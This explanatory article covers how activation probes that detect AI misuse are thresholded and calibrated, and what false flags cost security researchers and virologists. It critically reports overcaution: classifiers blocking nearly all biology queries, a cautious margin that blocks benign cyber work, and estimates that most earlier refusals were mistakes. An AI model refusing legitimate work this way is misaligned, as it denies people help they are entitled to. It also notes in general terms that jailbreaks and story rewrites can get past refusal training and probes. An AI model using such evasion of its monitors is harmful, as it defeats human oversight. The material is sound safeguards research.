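# Setting thresholds for probes that detect AI misuse, and what false positives cost legitimate users

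## What a misuse probe does and whom it can wrongly flag

A misuse probe is a small classifier that an AI company attaches to a large language model to detect harmful requests. It computes a score from the numbers the model produces internally while processing a conversation. A higher score means the user is more likely to want help with, say, breaking into a computer network or producing a dangerous pathogen. When the score passes a threshold chosen by the company, the system may block the answer, send the conversation to a more thorough check, or let a less capable model reply.

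In practice, any threshold low enough to catch most misuse will also flag people who mean no harm, because some legitimate work looks a lot like an attack. Choosing a threshold therefore partly means deciding how much trouble to cause those people.

### From activations to a score

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses in its own computation. Activations encode much about the content of the text, and a simple classifier called a probe can detect some of it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's plain-language account of its own system, compares them to gut intuitions. Certain patterns of activations tend to occur when the text is harmful, and the probe is a formula fitted to those patterns.

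To build a probe, developers collect conversations and label each as harmful or harmless. They run the language model on these conversations, save its activations, and adjust the probe's weights until it gives high scores to the harmful conversations and low scores to the harmless ones. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this for cyberattack requests in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They used prompts that security experts had curated and labelled, and took activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained on both the user's request and the model's answer, and used activations from every layer. Their labels came from a larger classifier they had already trained to recognise material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.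 In both cases the probe learns to reproduce the labels, so if a vaccine question is labelled harmful, the probe learns to score such questions as harmful.

The simplest version is the linear probe. Write $x$ for the list of activations at some point in the text, $w$ for a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ for a constant. The score is

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

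Here $w \cdot x$ is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps that sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, and a sum of −4 gives about 0.02. The score looks like a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that about 88% of requests scored 0.88 are harmful.

The probe then flags the request if $p > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Developers can change $\tau$ without retraining anything. Raising it can only remove requests from the flagged set, so it reduces false alarms but lets more misuse through.

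The formula gives a score at every token, and a conversation may have thousands of them, so the developer also has to decide how to combine the scores. If one high score is enough, a single odd token can get an innocent conversation flagged. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the weighted sums over 16 consecutive tokens during training, and use a similar running average in operation. They also penalise confident false alarms heavily during training, because the probe runs while the model is still writing and one flag cuts off the rest of the output.

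Averaging over too many tokens has the opposite problem. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on prompts that contained very large amounts of computer code, some with a hidden attack request. When they averaged the probe's scores over the whole prompt, it missed 99% of the attacks, because a few harmful lines barely change the average across a million harmless tokens. When they used the highest value of a running average instead, the probe missed under 2% of the attacks but flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts. They also tested more elaborate probes, which contain small neural networks and learn how much weight to give each token. The one they selected for further experiments missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

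### Why not just rely on refusals, or on a second model?

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests. The model writes these refusals as part of its response. Google's researchers consider refusal training useful but too easy to get around, because users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts worded to bypass it. Refusal training also has no threshold for the developer to adjust. To make a model slightly less likely to refuse biology questions, the developer must retrain it or change its instructions.

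An external classifier is a separate language model that takes the text of the conversation and returns a judgement on whether it is harmful. It can be a general-purpose model with a prompt describing what to look for, or a model that the developer has trained for the job. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules on allowed and forbidden content. External classifiers can be very good, but they have to process the whole conversation again from the beginning. Kramár and colleagues point out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches could double the cost of the service.

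A probe avoids nearly all of that expense because the activations already exist. In an example using Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the 27-billion-parameter version has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A linear probe on all of them needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. An external classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs roughly 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many. This difference makes it affordable to screen every conversation instead of a sample. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers, which had no probe, added 23.7% to computing costs. The company says its later system, which runs a probe first, adds about 1%.

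The probe detects attacks despite taking little compute. The same researchers compared it with two external classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract weapons-related information. They set all three to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. The probe let through fewer attacks than the smaller external classifier and nearly matched the larger one.

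It also flagged benign scientific requests more often. The paper gives no figure for the difference, although it matters to working scientists. The three classifiers had the same false-alarm rate on everyday chat but differed in how often they flagged benign scientific requests. A false-positive rate describes the mix of requests it was measured on, so people whose requests are very different can learn little from it.

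### Four outcomes and three rates

Each request is either harmful or legitimate, and the system either flags it or does not. The table shows these four outcomes with invented counts for 10,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 (false positives) | 9,801 (true negatives) | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

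*Recall* is the share of harmful requests that the system flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of legitimate requests that it flags, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged requests that are harmful, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%.

People often confuse the last two. More than half of the flags here are wrong, even though a 1% false-positive rate sounds as though 99% of them must be right. The false-positive rate is the chance that any one request from a legitimate user will be flagged, while precision is the share of flags that reviewers can expect to be real.

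### Dual use

To use the table, someone must be able to sort requests into harmful and legitimate. In cybersecurity and biology this is often the hard part, because much of the knowledge is dual use. The same help can serve a defender or an attacker, a vaccine developer or someone who wants to start an epidemic. Three kinds of user illustrate the difficulty.

A misuse probe can wrongly flag a penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its own systems and report the weak points. In a July 2026 post on the safeguards of its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic puts penetration testing in a category it calls high-risk dual use, along with writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and gaining higher privileges on a machine. Security professionals do these tasks every day, and the tasks are risky because they imitate an attack. Unlike a criminal, the tester has a contract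 that authorises the work, but the model's activations can't reflect that contract unless the tester mentions it, and a criminal can claim to have one too.

A virologist can be wrongly flagged for a similar reason. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that to make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons programme may ask the same question, word for word, about how to grow it more efficiently.

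The biology student who asks how a virus enters a cell, or why one strain spreads faster than another, uses much of the virologist's vocabulary, but the answers are in textbooks and would give an attacker almost no help. Flagging the student is simply a mistake, and a better classifier could avoid it. But a classifier that has only the conversation can't reliably avoid flagging the tester and the virologist, because the conversation doesn't contain the information that would clear them.

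Hard negatives are legitimate requests that closely resemble harmful ones, and researchers deliberately include them in training and test data. The security examples that Kramár and colleagues used include questions about how past break-ins happened, requests to check code for vulnerabilities, and queries from learners on security training platforms. Their selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short hard negatives but only 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests. On these figures, a legitimate request from someone learning or practising security is about ten times as likely to set off the probe as an ordinary programmer's. The problem isn't limited to probes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as an external classifier, flagged 14.1% of the hard negatives and 0.3% of the ordinary requests.

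"False positive" can also be defined in two ways. In its biology post, Anthropic defines it as a classifier firing on content outside its intended scope. When Fable 5 came out, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Since an update in August 2026, educational and everyday health questions should mostly get through, while virology, toxicology and molecular design questions still go to a less capable model. By the company's definition, a flag on the student is now a false positive, but a flag on the virologist is not. Judged by what the two people were trying to do, both flags are false positives. The second definition is more useful for assessing how safeguards burden legitimate users, and a published error rate that follows the developer's definition will leave the virologist out.

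Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released with the model in September, describes a wider "safety margin" for cybersecurity, in which the classifiers still block some benign or borderline uses out of caution. The company reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Those that remain are partly errors and partly the result of Anthropic's decision to accept some false positives.

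### Where probes are in use

Only a few cases of probes in deployed systems are publicly documented. Kramár and colleagues say that Google has put probes for detecting cyberattack misuse into public versions of Gemini. They describe their experiments in detail, but not the exact probe or threshold in the live product.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the production system Anthropic uses to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to an external classifier. In February, Anthropic announced six new cybersecurity probes with Claude Opus 4.6. It was then using them to track different forms of misuse, and said it might soon introduce real-time blocking. Fortune (2026) reported that the probes monitor the model's internal activity while it generates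 a response, and that Anthropic acknowledged the new safeguards would cause some friction for legitimate security researchers.

Many of the complaints about over-flagging concern Claude Fable 5, but in its posts about the model Anthropic refers only to "classifiers", without specifying whether they are probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 confirms that a probe is used for cybersecurity. It screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, and its verdict and that of a separate language model then together determine whether to block. When Fable 5 blocks a penetration tester's request, both systems were therefore involved, and the tester can't tell from the block alone which was more at fault.

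The same card mentions classifiers for biology but no probe. There may well be one, since Anthropic modelled the cyber safeguards on its Constitutional Classifiers, and the January version of those used a probe for biological weapons. But the company's August post describes the biology safeguards only as smaller, automated AI systems, which may or may not mean probes. A virologist's trouble with Fable 5 is therefore good evidence of how strict safeguards can hinder a scientist, but rather poor evidence of how accurate probes are.

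## Why most flags are false when misuse is rare

In the earlier table of invented counts, one request in a hundred was harmful and about half of the flags were correct. The misuse these probes are meant to detect is probably much rarer than that. As harmful requests become rarer, the probe catches fewer of them, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all the traffic was already legitimate. Precision therefore falls even though the probe distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones as well as before.

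### Precision from Bayes' rule

Write $\pi$ for the base rate, $r$ for recall and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Of all requests, a share $r\pi$ are harmful and flagged, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ are legitimate and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose that a service receives a million requests, that ten of them are harmful, and that recall is 90%. (The ten is an assumption for the sake of the example and doesn't come from any measurement.) The system then flags nine harmful requests, and the number of false flags depends on $f$:

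| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 9 | about 7,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.05% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | about 9 | 50% |

Kramár and colleagues measured the first rate for their selected probe on ordinary coding requests. The second comes from the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal in a month-long trial on live traffic. That figure includes any requests the system was right to flag, so the false-positive rate can be at most about 0.05%. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be more than fifty times lower than 0.05%.

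A flag with a precision of 2% is still informative. It multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by $r/f$, which is 1,800 in the middle row, raising them from about one in 100,000 to about one in 56. That may well justify a closer look at the request, but it is a much weaker reason to block the request, since the company would turn away about 56 legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped.

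Improving recall raises precision only slightly. Catching all ten harmful requests would raise it from 1.8% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 3.5%.

Intrusion detection in computer security has the same problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered software that searches a network's logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson assumes a small installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while forgetting how rare the event is.

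Axelsson's main concern was that a security officer who finds that nearly every alarm is false will soon ignore all of them, including the real ones. Axelsson also doubted that any detector could reach a false alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 and still catch even half of the intrusions.

### Who receives the false flags

So far $f$ has been a single number for all legitimate users. Suppose instead that 2% of legitimate traffic is security work, that the system flags 6.7% of it, as Google's probe did with hard negatives, and that it flags 0.05% of everything else. In a million legitimate requests:

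| | Requests | False-positive rate | False flags | Share of false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security work | 20,000 | 6.7% | 1,340 | 73% |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 0.05% | 490 | 27% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.18% | 1,830 | 100% |

Almost no user's rate is close to the 0.18% average, which is more than three times the rate for most users and less than a thirtieth of the rate for security workers.

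The 73% share of false flags that go to security work depends heavily on the assumptions. The 2% share of traffic is invented, and the two false-positive rates come from different companies' systems. If the rest of the traffic had the 0.7% rate of Google's own probe, security work would receive about 16% of the false flags. That is still eight times its share of the traffic, but most of the false flags would fall on other traffic.

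Attackers' requests are probably concentrated in security traffic, but this makes up for less of the higher false-positive rate there than one might expect. If all ten harmful requests from the earlier example arrived alongside the 20,000 legitimate security requests, the system would flag nine of them and 1,340 legitimate ones, so under 1% of the flags on security work would be right. Harmful requests would be much more common there than in traffic overall, but the false-positive rate exceeds the assumed 0.05% by an even larger factor, so precision would be lower than the 1.8% in the first example.

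Other detectors also show differences of this kind. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) tests a detector called LADE on harmless questions from several fields. With the open model Qwen3-8B, LADE wrongly flagged 12.1% of the security questions, 4.5% of the medical ones and 0.5% of the legal ones. But with three of the six models tested, it flagged none of the 750 security questions, and with five of the six it flagged a larger share of medical questions than security questions. Security professionals are therefore not always the group most often wrongly flagged. A developer has to measure the rates for each group, and measure them again when the underlying model changes.

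### How flags add up for one person

A rate per request can also give a poor idea of what happens to someone who uses a model all day. If each legitimate request has a chance $f$ of being flagged, and the errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one flag in $n$ requests is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a person who sends 50 requests per working day for four weeks, or 1,000 in total, has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. At 6.7%, ten requests are enough for a 50% chance, so a penetration tester could expect a false flag within a morning.

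For the same reason, flag rates per request and per session are hard to compare. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. If about 0.1% of requests are flagged, a session of fifty requests has about a 5% chance of triggering a flag, while for a session of one request the two rates are the same.

False flags are almost certainly not independent. People ask about the same subjects repeatedly, and whatever made the probe misclassify a virologist's first question is likely to be present in the next. Suppose the average false positive rate is again 0.05% per request, but 1% of users have a rate of 5% and the other 99% are never flagged. After 1,000 requests each, about 1% of users will have had a false flag, instead of the 39% expected under independence. Those users will have had around 50 false flags each, and the total number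 of false flags is the same in both cases.

Correlated errors thus affect fewer people, but affect them much more often. There is a hint of this in Google's data. The selected probe flagged 11.5% of harmless security conversations with several turns, whereas independent errors at 6.7% per turn would flag 13% after two turns. The comparison is rough because the conversations were synthetic and came from a different test set. A company could count false flags per user to see how its own errors are distributed, since the average rate doesn't show this.

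### How rare misuse really is

The ten in a million was an assumption, and there is no good replacement for it in the public evidence. Threat reports mostly count the operations or accounts that developers have caught. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only bans with enough detail to study. Anthropic identified the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the data leave out any misuse that both missed.

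Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million accounts banned from January to June 2026, about eight times the 1.45 million that Anthropic reported for the previous six months. This total doesn't measure misuse, because bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. Anthropic doesn't give the total number of accounts, so the share banned can't be calculated, and a share of accounts would in any case differ from a share of requests. The eightfold rise might reflect more abuse, better detection, or people opening new accounts after a ban.

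The same page reports 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans, so about one appeal in ten succeeded. The error rate for all bans may differ, because people who appeal probably aren't typical of those banned, and some who were wrongly banned won't have appealed.

A low count of detected cases is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that these are the most notable cases, not typical misuse. Only one case involved the Fable or Mythos models, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on a model's outputs. Anthropic's account suggests that strict safeguards may have kept attackers on weaker models, but any attackers who got through unnoticed would also be missing from the count.

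It can even be unclear which requests to count as misuse. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. One company may then see only a harmless-looking fragment. Anthropic says that sophisticated actors disguise dangerous biology tasks as ordinary research. Even an expert who read every biology request might therefore count some harmful ones as legitimate.

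Counting flags also doesn't give the base rate, especially on Fable 5, because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin for it. But the flag rate does limit how high the base rate can be. If the system behind the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues report catches 90% of real misuse, then harmful requests of the type it covers made up at most 0.056% of traffic, or about one in 1,800, even if every flag was correct. The true share could be anywhere from zero to that limit, so precision could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

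Cunningham and colleagues cite a refusal rate of 0.38% for Anthropic's first-generation classifiers. If harmful requests were no more common then than the ceiling allows, at least 85% of those refusals were mistakes. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different periods and different models, but the gap between them is large enough that most of the refusals would still be mistakes even if the figures were considerably off.

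### Estimating misuse from the flag rate

With a measured false-positive rate, one can in principle do better than a ceiling. Epidemiologists often need to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Let $q$ be the share of all requests that the system flags. It consists of true and false flags:

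$$q = r\pi + f(1-\pi)$$

Solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

The numerator subtracts the flags expected from false positives alone, and dividing by the denominator corrects for harmful requests that the system missed. In the million-request example, the system flags about 509 requests, so $q$ is 0.0509%. With $f$ at 0.05% and $r$ at 90%, the formula gives ten harmful requests per million, which matches the number in the example.

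Suppose the true false-positive rate, $f$, is 0.05%. If the developer believes it is 0.045%, the formula gives about 66 harmful requests per million. If the developer believes it is 0.055%, the formula gives minus 46. This 10% error in $f$ equals 50 requests per million, five times the actual number of harmful requests. The formula fails whenever misuse is rarer than the uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

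Testing the system on more legitimate requests reduces that uncertainty, but slowly. Edwards and colleagues give a variance formula in which the part due to uncertainty about $f$ is

$$\frac{f(1-f)(1-\pi)^2}{m(r-f)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of requests, known to be legitimate, on which the developer measured $f$. With $m$ at 100,000, the standard error from this source alone is about 79 per million. Chance variation in the number of flags adds about 25 per million if the developer looks at only a million live requests. A large company can make the second error negligible by counting flags over more traffic. It can't reduce the first that way, because it needs requests that someone has verified as legitimate.

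Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalyse a well-known survey whose positive results might all have been false. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of their sample, they estimated that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected, which implied at least 50 times as many infections as reported cases. But when the test was checked on 401 samples known to be negative, two came back positive. That suggests a false-positive rate of about 0.5%, with enough uncertainty that false positives might account for all 50 results. Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis gave a 95% interval of 0 to 1.8% for the share of residents who had been infected.

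The Bayesian method treats the error rates as uncertain and rules out negative estimates. This is better than reporting minus 46 harmful requests per million, but it doesn't make up for the missing information about $f$. For a misuse probe with similarly little evidence, an interval that reflected the uncertainty would probably start at zero.

More testing won't help if the test requests differ from live traffic. Edwards and colleagues stress that the error rates must carry over to the population under study, and there is good reason to doubt that a probe's error rates do. Recall varies with the type of attack. Google's selected probe missed about 2% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks but 42% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. That uncertainty would change the estimate by less than a factor of two. The false-positive rate is the more serious problem, because it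 depends on who is using the service. In the example with two groups, if security work grew from 2% to 3% of traffic, false flags would rise from about 1,830 to about 2,500 per million. A developer who still assumed the old rate would mistakenly infer more than 700 new harmful requests per million, when the only change was that more security professionals had signed up.

The developer can avoid relying on $f$ by having experts read a random sample of flagged requests. The share they judge harmful directly estimates precision, and multiplying it by $q$ and dividing by $r$ gives the base rate. But reviewers make mistakes too, especially with dual-use requests. Suppose they read all 509 flags in the example and wrongly judge just 2% of the 500 legitimate ones to be harmful. They would count ten legitimate requests as attacks in addition to the nine real ones, roughly doubling the estimate.

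## Turning a probe's score into a probability

The base rate also affects what a single score means. If only one request in 100,000 is harmful, there is probably about a one in 5,000 chance that the user behind a flagged request with a score of 0.95 is planning harm. A reviewer who sees that score may mistake it for a 95% chance.

### Correcting for the training mix

Developers usually train a probe on a far higher proportion of misuse than it will encounter in service. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, and *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) used 2,000 of each. Realistic proportions would have been impractical, since a random sample of 4,000 live requests would probably contain no misuse. But a probe trained on equal numbers gives scores suited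 to a service where half of all requests are misuse.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to write in terms of odds: the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. With $x$ for the activations and $\pi$ for the base rate, as before,

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{legitimate}\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid \text{harmful})}{P(x\mid \text{legitimate})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

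The first factor on the right compares how often harmful and legitimate requests produce these activations. It doesn't depend on how many requests of each kind there are, so only the prior odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, differ between training and live traffic. If a probe trained with a harmful share of $\pi_t$ gives a score $p$, the corrected probability $p^*$ satisfies

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}$$

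If a probe is trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the training odds are 1. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19, and if one request in 100,000 is harmful, the prior odds are about 0.00001. Multiplying these gives odds of 0.00019, or about a 0.02% probability that the request is harmful. A score of 0.999 would give a probability of about 1%, and a request would have to score 0.99999 to be as likely harmful as harmless.

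The same score can mean different things on two probes, because not every probe is trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, found that with only one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones worked better on average than balancing them.

For a linear probe, the correction in the example subtracts about 11.5 from the sum inside the sigmoid. Every score falls but their order stays the same, so a developer who moves the threshold to match will flag the same requests. The correction matters when someone uses the score as a probability, for instance to decide whether the expected harm justifies a block.

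The formula also depends on two assumptions. The first is that only the proportions of harmful and legitimate requests have changed, not the requests themselves. Suppose security questions, which tend to score high, make up a tenth of the harmless training examples but only 2% of live traffic. Legitimate requests will then score high less often in service than in training, and the formula will make a high score look less alarming than it should. If the training data contain too few questions from virologists, the formula will make a high score look more alarming than it should.

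The other assumption is that the scores were accurate probabilities on the training mix. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which uses probes to check a model's reasoning, does not call its probe scores probabilities because its training methods give extra weight to the rarer class. This shifts the scale of the scores, and no later step corrects the shift.

### Fitting scores to observed frequencies

Such a step is called calibration. The developer takes labelled examples that the probe did not train on, looks at how often each score goes with harm, and fits a function from scores to frequencies. Three methods are common. With $z$ for the probe's sum before the sigmoid:

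- **Platt scaling** replaces the score with $\sigma(az+c)$. The number $a$ stretches or compresses the scores and $c$ shifts them. Two numbers don't take much data to fit, but the result is poor if the true relationship doesn't follow this curve.
- **Temperature scaling** uses $\sigma(z/T)$, with a single number $T$ that makes all scores more or less extreme. It needs the least data. However, a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5, so it can't correct for a changed base rate, which requires a shift.
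- **Isotonic regression** fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. Each step is as high as the share of harmful examples on it. It can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data and can easily fit noise.

Calibrating on live traffic is rarely practical. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, experts would have to label about ten million to find 100 harmful ones. It is easier to calibrate on a set with a much higher proportion of harmful examples and then apply the correction for prior odds.

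Few papers measure how well probes are calibrated, and the ones below used benchmarks, not live traffic with a realistic share of misuse. They mostly report expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort examples into bins by score, often ten bins of equal width. They take the gap between the average score and the share of positives in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of examples in its bin.

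Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes to detect false medical statements and found an average error of 0.341. Platt scaling reduced the error to 0.135. Isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.234, probably because they had about 100 examples to fit it on. The best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across writing styles. By contrast, *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports errors of 0.010 or less.

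Two papers test calibration on tasks closer to misuse detection. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that its safety classifiers, which also read activations, are reasonably well calibrated on a public set of harmful and harmless prompts. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake could do serious damage. Their probes' calibration differed between datasets, and the scores were mostly too low. But half of their test examples were high-stakes, so the same scores would probably be far too high on traffic where such conversations are rare.

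A probe can have a very low calibration error and still be badly wrong at the scores that matter for a threshold. Suppose that a probe correctly gives nearly all of a million requests a score of about 0, but gives 500 of them a score of 0.95 when only nine of those are harmful. Those 500 scores overstate the probability of harm by about 0.93. Averaged over the million requests, the error is about 0.0005, a hundredth of the 0.05 that Mishra and colleagues give as the usual limit for good calibration. Grouping scores into bins also hides large differences between high scores. With balanced training and a base rate of one in 100,000, scores between 0.9 and 0.99999 correspond to probabilities from 0.009% to 50%, but all of them fall in the same bin.

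Better calibration also doesn't make a probe better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tested detectors for instructions hidden in a model's input. Several ranked attacks above harmless prompts fairly reliably but did poorly under a strict limit on false positives. The paper suggests that poor calibration may be the cause and leaves open whether temperature scaling would help. Temperature scaling can't raise recall at a given false-positive rate on any fixed set of requests, because it doesn't change the order of the scores. It can only make a threshold chosen in advance a more sensible cutoff.

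### From token scores to one score

All of this treats a request as having one score, but a probe computes one at every token. Write $s_j$ for the probe's sum at token $j$ of $n$. Developers can combine these sums in several ways:

- the mean, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j s_j$
- the maximum, $\max_j s_j$
- the highest value of a moving average, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the newest token
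- attention, $\sum_j a_j v_j$, where the probe computes a value $v_j$ for each token and learns how large its weight $a_j$ should be. The weights always add up to 1.

The choice may not matter much on short prompts, but it can determine whether the probe works at all on long ones, as Kramár and colleagues found in their tests. They chose every threshold using only short prompts, and their long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

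| Way of combining | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% |
| Moving average, highest value | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% |
| Maximum | 1.9% | 44% | 8% | 0% |
| Attention within short windows, highest value | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

The maximum fails on long prompts because every token is another chance for a false alarm. The formula for repeated requests, $1-(1-f)^n$, applies here too. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being flagged, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The real increase is less steep because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, but it can still be large. Another maximum-based probe in the same tests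 flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones.

Attention has the opposite problem. Suppose an attack contains 20 revealing tokens, and the probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, those 20 receive 95% of the total weight. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, they receive 2%, so the score mostly reflects harmless code.

The last row of the table shows the probe that Google's researchers selected. It applies attention within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, so an attack has to stand out only from the text immediately around it. Training the plain attention probe on long prompts also brought both of its error rates on long prompts below 1.5%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

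No method is best for every purpose. McKenzie and colleagues, whose texts had at most about 4,000 tokens, found that the mean and attention worked better than the maximum, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. An attack request, however, can be a single sentence. Whichever method is used, a false-positive rate measured on short prompts is a poor guide to the rate for someone who uploads an entire codebase for a security review. A developer would have to measure the rate separately for different lengths, and might need a different threshold for each.

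### Training a probe to run during the answer

Anthropic's probe is a streaming classifier that can cut off an answer at any token, so whether an answer is stopped depends, in effect, on the highest score anywhere in it. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with averaging and a heavy penalty for confident false alarms, which keep isolated errors from stopping harmless answers.

With averaging, the sum at token $t$ becomes

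$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} s_{t-k}$$

Suppose the tokens of a harmless answer all have sums of −3, except for one odd token at +20. On its own, that token would score almost 1. The average over 16 tokens is about −1.6, which gives a score of 0.17. In deployment, the probe uses a moving average instead, so that it has to store only one number between tokens. The more weight this average gives the newest token, the more a single odd token can shift it. Google's version gave the newest token half the weight, so the same odd token would have raised the average to 8.5. This may be one reason Google's probe flagged so many long harmless prompts.

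The second change concerns the labels. Each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge unfinished ones. Take two exchanges that begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns to weapons and the other doesn't. Ordinary training penalises the probe at every token for disagreeing with the final label. Over the shared paragraph, its best response is a score of 0.5, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the penalty at each position by how harmful the probe considers the text there:

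$$L = \sum_t w_t\,\ell(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\ell$ is the usual cross-entropy loss, which penalizes a wrong prediction more heavily when the probe is more confident. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so a low score on the opening paragraph adds almost nothing to the loss, even if the exchange later turns harmful.

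The weighting penalizes confident false alarms heavily. Suppose a harmless exchange has 980 positions that score −6 and 20 that score +4. A plain average of the penalties would be about 0.08, because the many correct positions dilute the few wrong ones. The weighted average is about 4, because nearly all the weight falls on the 20 wrong positions.

Each change helped the probe catch more attacks when the researchers held its refusal rate on ordinary chat at 0.1%, and the two together worked best. The researchers cut the test conversations to 20,000 tokens, so the result doesn't show how the probe behaves on much longer ones. The weighting also makes the score harder to read as a probability. In the example, half of the exchanges turn harmful after the shared paragraph, but the training encourages a score well below 0.5.

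### When to calibrate again

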